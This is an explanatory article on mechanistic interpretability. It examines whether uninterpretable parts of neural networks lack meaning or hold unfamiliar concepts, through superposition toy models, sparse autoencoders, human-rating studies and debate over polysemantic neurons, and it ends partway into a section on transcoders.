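# Are the parts of neural networks that people cannot interpret meaningless, or beyond human understanding?

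## What would it mean for part of a neural network to have no meaning?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers can record every number that a network computes, and they have worked out what some of those numbers stand for. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists single units that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line of text. Many other parts fit no description that anyone has come up with. They might do nothing of interest, or they might do something that researchers have divided up badly, that people have no word for yet, or that no human could ever follow.

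A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, example after example, to reduce the network's errors, so no engineer decides what any one neuron will respond to.

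A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. If h₀ is the list that encodes the token at the start, then after layer ℓ, ignoring some rescaling, the list is

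h_ℓ = h₀ + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

Some of what a layer adds comes from attention, which carries information from one position to another. The rest comes from a block that works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. In the classic design a neuron's activation is

a = σ(w · h + b),

where w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is the nonlinear function. The neuron then adds a copy of a second list, v, to the residual stream, scaled by a. So w settles which states of the stream excite the neuron, and v settles what it passes on to later layers.

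Both neurons and directions in the space of activations are candidates for meaningful parts. A direction is a fixed list of numbers φ, and its strength on a given input is the product φ · h, where h is the list of activations. A feature here means any such candidate unit of representation, whether or not people can name what it stands for. Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that match a concept people can interpret.

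### How researchers label a neuron

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by running a large collection of text or images through the network, picking out the inputs that activate the neuron most, and looking for what they share. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron of an older model, GPT-2, and then predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. They scored each label by how well the predictions matched the real activations. The Decoder's article *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons, of which just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better.

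The other 299 may still mean something, because GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and a neuron can be hard to label for many reasons. High scores can also mislead. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly learn nothing about its weaker activations. These raters also don't check whether the neuron activates on everything that fits the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels as claims that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in the label, and found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

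### Vehicle and content

Philosophers who write about mental representation distinguish a vehicle from its content. The ink marks in the word "cat" are a vehicle, and cats are the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges interpretability researchers to make the same distinction, because the field uses "feature" both for a direction inside a model and for the thing in the world it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a network, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, and the content is the regularity that the pattern tracks and that later computation relies on.

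Calling part of a neural network "meaningless" can mean that people have no label for it, which is a fact about their vocabulary, or that it represents nothing, which is a fact about the network. In either case, researchers can see the part's exact numerical values.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into tests for language models. The tests split a network at some layer, so that the first part turns an input into a list of activations and the second turns those activations into an output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to do its task, and if they could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Harding includes the third condition because she wants representations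 to explain failures as well as successes, such as when a model classifies a sentence as ungrammatical because it has taken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The condition is also hard to apply to parts that people cannot interpret, since they would have to identify the property before they could detect an error about it.

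As a working test, a pattern of activations has content if it tracks some regularity across inputs and later computation uses it. Experimenters look for evidence of use through causal interventions, changing an internal activation and measuring the effect on the rest of the computation or the output.

Tracking a property is not enough to give part of a network meaning. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, but nothing in the tree uses it. Networks can also carry information that is not needed for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied models whose task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property from the model's activations. The probes recovered linguistic properties that the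 task did not require. In controlled synthetic tasks, their accuracy was well above chance even when the property was scattered through the data as random noise.

Being used by the network is also not enough to give a part meaning. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in the residual stream of the model LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the typical one. When they set the four largest to zero, average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when they instead fixed each of the four at its average value, accuracy was 68.94%. The network needs these activations to be large but does not need them to vary with the input. They work like constants learned in training, although their position depends a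 little on the text, since in this model they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Zeroing a part therefore tests whether the network needs it. To test whether the network needs the information in it, researchers can replace the part with its average.

A feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet passes the test. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence that it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature activates on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, which is evidence against it standing for bridges or landmarks in general. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

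The tracking evidence here is strong, but the intervention is less decisive than it looks, because ten times the maximum is a state the network never reaches on its own. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an experiment of this kind shows that a variable can be used to control behaviour, and that further evidence must show that the model ordinarily uses that variable in its computation. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported.

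### Freiesleben's demand

The working test covers any regularity, whereas *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) considers when a unit represents a concept that people have. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had ideas about hunting that are now lost. On this account, a part of a network represents a human concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept (coactivation) and also plays the concept's functional role. Playing that role means that removing or altering the part removes or alters what the network can do with the concept. A part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and without it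 the network should fail at sums it used to get right.

Freiesleben thinks that famous examples from image classifiers fall short. Network dissection, a method from 2017, compares the image regions that activate a unit with the regions where people have marked a concept, and divides the overlap by the total area the two cover. A score of 0.04 counted as a match, and the best examples reached only about 0.3. In one classifier, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In later experiments, removing units reduced performance on the class concerned by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little damage. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it is a prediction and not a measurement. When many units have the same function, removing any one of them can have little effect even if removing them all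 would do serious damage.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the same requirement to language models: a feature should both fit a description in human terms and work in the computation much as the concept works for people. But a unit that matches no human concept in this way may still function as a concept in the computation. Freiesleben expects such cases and speculates that, for pure prediction, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do.

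### Finding a feature and putting it into words

An experimenter can run the working test without naming the regularity. They copy a part's activation from one input into the network's run on another and see whether the output shifts in a consistent way. If it does, the part carries something that the network uses, and the experimenter can strengthen or weaken it without having a name for it.

Saying what part of a network stands for is a further step, and it can fail for reasons outside the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) rejects the assumption that every neuron has one correct description in text. Some neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated (they are "polysemantic"), and some respond to graphical patterns that people can see easily but would struggle to describe. Some methods are also limited to concepts that people choose in advance. One popular technique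 uses examples that people have collected to find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept, so, as Freiesleben notes, it cannot find a concept for which nobody can supply examples.

### Four verdicts on an unreadable part

If every attempt to label a part of a network has failed, several explanations are possible, and each leads to different expectations. The part may have no meaning. It may have a meaning that researchers missed because they divided the network in the wrong way. For instance, a network may represent many features with overlapping directions, which is called superposition, so that a single neuron responds partly to several features. The part may use a concept that people have no word for yet but could learn. Or it may use a concept that no human could understand.

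| Verdict | Causal interventions | Retraining from a new random start | Human learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No content | Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input, makes no difference | The part need not return, and preventing it costs no accuracy | Studying the part does not help people predict what the network will do |
| Content, wrongly cut | Changing the part disturbs several unrelated behaviours, which a better cut separates | The part differs from run to run, while the better-cut pieces return | People struggle with the part but can name the pieces |
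| Unfamiliar concept | Changing the part has a consistent effect that no existing word covers | The part tends to return if the task rewards the distinction | People learn to sort new cases and can coin a word |
| Ungraspable concept | As for an unfamiliar concept | As for an unfamiliar concept | People fail however long and however well others teach them |

These are expectations, not proofs, and the retraining column needs the most care. Massive activations appear in many models, including Llama, Mixtral, Falcon and GPT-2, although their values carry almost no information about the input. A part can reappear after retraining because the architecture favours it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) showed that design changes can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Retraining is therefore better evidence about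 content when the experimenter varies the design as well as the random start.

Calling a part "wrongly cut" also suggests that there is a right way to divide the network. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, since biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. The verdict still holds in a weaker form: one way of dividing the network is better than another if it lets researchers predict and control more of what the network does. More than one verdict can also apply to the same part, because a wrongly cut neuron could mix a familiar concept with an unfamiliar one.

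Any conclusion that a part has no meaning is provisional, because a part that makes no difference on ten thousand test sentences may matter on a kind of input that nobody tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near.

It is even harder to show that part of a network represents a concept beyond human understanding. Inside the network, such a concept would look the same as an unfamiliar one that people could learn, so only trying to teach it to people can distinguish them. One person learning the concept would show that humans can understand it, but a failed lesson would leave both possibilities open, because the teaching may be at fault.

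## Can mixing make meaningful parts look meaningless?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. No single label fits it, although each of the four kinds of text is easy to name. If the network tracks all four separately and only stores them in shared neurons, this neuron is hard to read because a single neuron is the wrong unit to interpret.

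Superposition is the best-developed account of how mixing could make meaningful parts look meaningless. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data, so they knew the features in advance. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At S = 0.95, a feature is active (nonzero) in one input in twenty on average. Many properties of real text are plausibly much sparser, since hardly any sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge or contain a DNA sequence.

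The network has to squeeze the n features into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction w_i of feature i, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To reconstruct feature i, the network takes the dot product w_i · h and adds a constant b_i. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

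Before the constant and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

w_i · h = |w_i|² x_i + the sum of (w_i · w_j) x_j over all the other features j.

The first term is the signal and the others are interference. Directions at right angles do not interfere, because their dot products are zero. But m dimensions have room for only m such directions, so any further feature must overlap with at least one other.

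The simplest case of mixing stores two features in one dimension. If their directions are +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exact when only one feature is active, but if both are fully active, h is zero and so are both readouts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how much the ReLU matters. Any linear readout without it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas with the ReLU the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

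Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two directions is −1/2, so when only one colour is present, the readings for the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network can learn such arrangements through training, but only under some conditions. When features were often active, the network stored the m most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did this no matter how rarely features were active. With the ReLU, as features became active less often, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones.

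### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the trained toy model arranged their directions in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. Suppose the directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, with the first lying along the axis of the first neuron. That neuron's activation for each feature on its own is the cosine of the angle:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

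The first neuron responds positively to three features, strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5. A researcher who looked only at its strongest activations might correctly label it as responding to feature 1 but miss the other two. The second neuron is also mixed, with activations of 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95 for features 1 to 5. Yet the network has a separate direction for each of the five features.

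The mixture of features that each neuron responds to is also arbitrary here. Rotating the pentagon changes that mixture but not the angles between the features, so the network's output stays the same.

To recover the features, the network compares h with all five directions. When only one feature is active, its two neighbours each get a reading of 0.31. Setting each constant to −0.31 creates a threshold that removes this interference, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Trained models compensate by adjusting the lengths of the directions. The table shows what happens when one or two features are fully active.

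| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5, 0.19 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours on the pentagon, and the network reads both correctly when they occur together. Features 2 and 5 lie on either side of feature 1. When they occur together, each adds 0.31 to the reading for feature 1, and the total of 0.62 passes the threshold. The network then detects feature 1, which is absent, and misses features 2 and 5.

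This risk is worth taking when features are rarely active. Suppose each feature is either fully on or off, and is on 5% of the time. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.04. A network that dedicates one neuron to each of two features and outputs the average for the other three has an error of about 0.14. If each feature is on half the time, collisions are common and the dedicated neurons do better, with an error of about 0.75 compared with 1.5 for the pentagon.

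It therefore matters which features sit next to each other. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, and otherwise close together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with realistic correlations, training small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Interference often helped. For example, "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", and this contribution was usually correct. The months also formed a circle, as researchers had already seen in real language models. So the features that a mixed neuron combines may be related, and part of their overlap can reflect real patterns in the data.

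Larger networks can fit far more features than the pentagon suggests, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* lists the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models to compute absolute values with overlapping features, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. But they warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and in 2026 other researchers disputed whether the neurons of language models are mixed at all.

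### Undoing the mixture

If a network stores features this way, researchers can try to recover the original directions. Here they have only the activations, and do not know the features or even how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of candidate directions, called a dictionary, from a large number of recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation list h into feature strengths:

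f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e).

Its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the directions d_i, each of length 1:

ĥ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The matrix W_e, the constants b_d and b_e and the directions are all learned. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

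The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the dictionary already contains the five correct directions and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, so h = (1, 0). The autoencoder could reconstruct this list perfectly with feature 1 at strength 1, or with features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty favours the correct answer because its total strength is 1 rather than 3.24. But when features 2 and 5 are both fully active, h = (0.62, 0), and the penalty favours the wrong answer, because feature 1 at strength 0.62 gives the lowest total strength. Like the toy network, the method relies on few features being active at once.

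This training doesn't reward features for being understandable to people or for being used by the network, so it is informative when a learned feature has both a clear description and a matching effect on the network's output. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because a more powerful search method might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network cannot access. An autoencoder resembles the network's own layers, so its abilities should be roughly comparable to theirs.

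### What people made of the separated features

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion recorded lists of activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which accounted for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron that tracked this feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses the feature.

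To find out whether such features were typical, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation, both weak and strong, from 162 features and neurons. On a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median feature range scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented.

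Ratings from one person who had helped build the method are weak evidence, and the model was tiny. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude used a written description of each unit to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The dictionary was also incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. It lost the other 21% because the 4,096 features had missed or distorted something in the activations.

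Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison on a much larger group in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The 2026 version of their paper describes three online experiments with 481 participants, of whom 392 completed the task and passed the quality checks. They studied 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from its layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding parts together without subtracting any. This method serves the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder but works differently.

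In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant had to choose which new image belonged with the strongly activating ones. Each participant saw images for only neurons or only dictionary directions.

| Experiment | Dictionary directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 83.5% correct | 78.8% correct |
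| ResNet50, contrasting images matched by category | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, contrasting images matched by category | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The matching in the second and third experiments made it harder for people to choose the right image without working out what the unit responds to. Without matching, if the contrasting images all showed monkeys and the others did not, people could simply reject the new image of a monkey. With matching, the dictionary's advantage on ResNet50 grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points. The classifiers' decisions were at least as sensitive to the dictionary directions as to the neurons, so the directions that people found easier to recognise also mattered to the classifiers.

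The neurons did much better here than in Jermyn's ratings, probably in part because participants saw only strongly activating images, and a mixed neuron looks most consistent at the top of its range. Guessing also inflates the scores. In a later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images in the original design with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which should have carried almost no information. People still chose correctly 60% of the time on ResNet-50. The moderate difference between the scores for neurons and dictionary directions is therefore better evidence than either score alone.

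### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network is using superposition. Shi and colleagues use Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Neurons can be polysemantic even when the features' directions do not overlap.

The simplest case of mixing is a rotation. Two features in two dimensions can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features with a strength of 0.71, positive or negative. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features without a larger dictionary. Mixing can also happen by accident during training. A network with enough neurons for every feature can still end up with two features sharing a neuron, because that neuron happened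 to respond slightly to both when its weights were randomly initialized.

Sharing a neuron between situations can even improve predictions. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up on trying to build language models with readable neurons by forcing very few to be active at a time.

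Some neurons look mixed because the computation needs a combination. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²],

and neurons that help to compute the first square respond when either x or y is large. Anyone who expects one neuron for x and another for y will call them polysemantic, but x + y is exactly the quantity that this method requires.

In other cases, the observer has overlooked what the inputs share. A neuron that activates for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neurons' responses to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. In language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the responses consistently overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was. Standard measures would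 count that overlap as superposition. Sparse autoencoders did not remove it, as 18% to 36% of their features blended several senses of a word.

The shared property can also be one that the observer has never learned. For example, a direction might track the entropy of a physical system, which is roughly the number of microscopic arrangements consistent with what can be measured. Entropy rises when a gas warms up, and also when two gases at the same temperature mix after the partition between them is removed. A researcher who knows no thermodynamics would see two seemingly unrelated triggers and conclude that the direction was mixed. Splitting it would destroy a single, useful quantity. Researchers may not be able to distinguish an unfamiliar concept from a badly divided one using activating examples alone.

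### What separation leaves open

Superposition is a claim about how a network stores features. It explains how a readable feature could be hidden among unreadable neurons, but it does not imply that every hidden feature is readable. In the pentagon, the five directions would have the same angles and interference whether they represented colours or properties that no person has noticed.

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has often rested on a stronger view, which its critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes runs through features stored as directions, and that each has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If so, a large enough dictionary of features would fully describe the network. There is good evidence that networks store some concepts, such as Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge, as directions. Extending this to all features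 and all computation requires two further assumptions, and either could be false even if the other is true.

A feature might have a precise function without corresponding to anything in the input. Programs often contain a counter that records how many times a step has repeated. If a network learned a similar counter, the counter could have its own direction, and later computation could depend on it. But a researcher who collected the texts that activated it most might find nothing in common among them, because the counter tracks the progress of the computation. To understand the counter, the researcher would need to know the procedure it belongs to.

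The right list of features is also unclear. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary can instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". All nine would be easy to label and fewer would be active at a time, but the list would hide how the network combines colour with shape. A dictionary could even have a separate entry for every training example, which would be perfectly sparse but give no insight. The same doubt applies to everyday concepts such as "dog", which could be one feature or a separate feature for each breed.

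Some knowledge may not be stored as a feature anywhere. A chess program that searches hundreds of positions can rank one move above another because of how the whole search turned out. Researchers might find that ranking inside the program, but there may be no internal variable that represents the reason for it. If language models have abilities of this kind, spread across many interacting steps, separating overlapping directions will not reveal them. This argument shows only that such abilities are possible, not how much of a real model's behaviour depends on them.

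In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues directly tested how well people understand features after separation. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, which process images, and analysed responses from 377 people. Participants saw examples of a feature and then either clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image or described it in words. On the clicking task, where chance was 50, the median score ranged from 71 for the model DINOv2 to 86 for a classifier trained on labelled images. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located them least accurately. Scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models performed visual tasks.

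Colin and colleagues suggest that the more general models may have developed "superhuman features", which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. Their data suggest a simpler explanation. Features that were active in a small, definite part of the image were easier both to locate and to name, and models with more of these features scored higher. The naming task may exaggerate their advantage because it compared each description with small crops taken around the point where the feature was most active, so someone who correctly described a property of the whole scene could score badly.

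## Were the neurons mixed in the first place?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in real networks mostly do not mix unrelated features. The essay attributes the famous cases of mixed neurons to weak tools and fixable faults in early networks, and says most neurons in modern models can be understood as they are.

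Cammarata had helped to make the opposite case by starting the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of those neurons counted as interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

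A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Poles matter because most current language models have gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream and multiply them:

g = w_g · h, u = w_u · h, a = SiLU(g) × u.

The function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) works as a gate. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g = 3, the activation is about 8.6 for u = 3 and −8.6 for u = −3. If g = −3, it stays within 0.43 of zero in both cases. So when the gate is open, a is roughly the product gu, which equals a difference of two squares:

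a ≈ ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

The first square dominates at the positive pole and the second at the negative pole. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the two poles therefore respond to directions roughly at right angles. Someone who examines both poles together may mistake two simple detectors for one mixed neuron. GPT-2's neurons have no gates, so this does not explain the 1.7%.

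### Cats, cars and dogs

Much of the early evidence for mixing came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its well-known neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, the neuron tracks a single property that observers had overlooked, like the neurons that respond to the word "bank" in any of its senses.

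The example that first introduced superposition was a circuit, a group of connected units that work together. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output spread into a set of apparently unrelated dog neurons. They inferred that the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would decode. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons do this. A pattern that later computation does not use fails the working test of content, so the dog neurons were not storing "car". He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This weakens the evidence for superposition from real networks, but not the evidence from toy models, which do decode their overlapping features.

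The people who first studied InceptionV1's last layer found almost no interpretable neurons, and the layer seemed hopeless to them. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would lead one to expect. Larger versions had several neurons for specific cars instead of one general car neuron.

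The retrained classifier shows that a network of that size can do the task with readable neurons. It is a different network, though, so it doesn't show that the original neurons were readable all along. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar evidence for language models. In its model, only the strongest few neurons in a group can be active at once, an approach that Bricken and colleagues had abandoned. The neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability, 43% higher than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. All 20 neurons the researchers examined by hand had a specific trigger, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story.

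### How a neuron acquires a second job

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from a process he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

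Recursive generalization predicts that each new job a neuron gets is close to one it already had, whereas in the pentagon example of superposition, a neuron's combination of features is arbitrary.

This is hard to test after training, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics, and someone who expects a chain will often find one. Records from training are a better check, since they show whether the intermediate step came first. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of InceptionV1's original design. The neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text looks like a harder case, since no small step obviously leads from one to the other.

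### Neurons at work in language models

Other researchers' measurements of what neurons do in language models give the essay firmer support than its own rough audits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb form, then kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average values.

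About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 preserved its preference almost perfectly. Holding those 200 fixed and leaving the rest alone almost eliminated the preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller or more accurate than those built from neurons.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because researchers measured a layer's output, which blends the contributions of all its neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also studied questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and altering them changed the model's answer.

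In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its weaker activations. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

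They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, so a vague description of the topic might often be enough. In a harder test, a model had to predict how strongly the neuron fired at each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted activations, which undid 73% of the damage they judged possible to undo. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

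These results apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where neurons have most of their influence on later computation. At these activations, most neurons had only one kind of role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a lens that translates a neuron's output into words to examine what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the Gospel writer John. An older automated description of the neuron covered only what activates it and does not mention John.

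The 1% figure is compatible with neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs, because unrelated inputs can require the same output. The figure also depends on the lens, so the count could miss a second contribution that no word captures.

### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

A transcoder is a second network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few learned features at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the activations it receives. Researchers turned to transcoders because they thought neurons were too mixed to work with.

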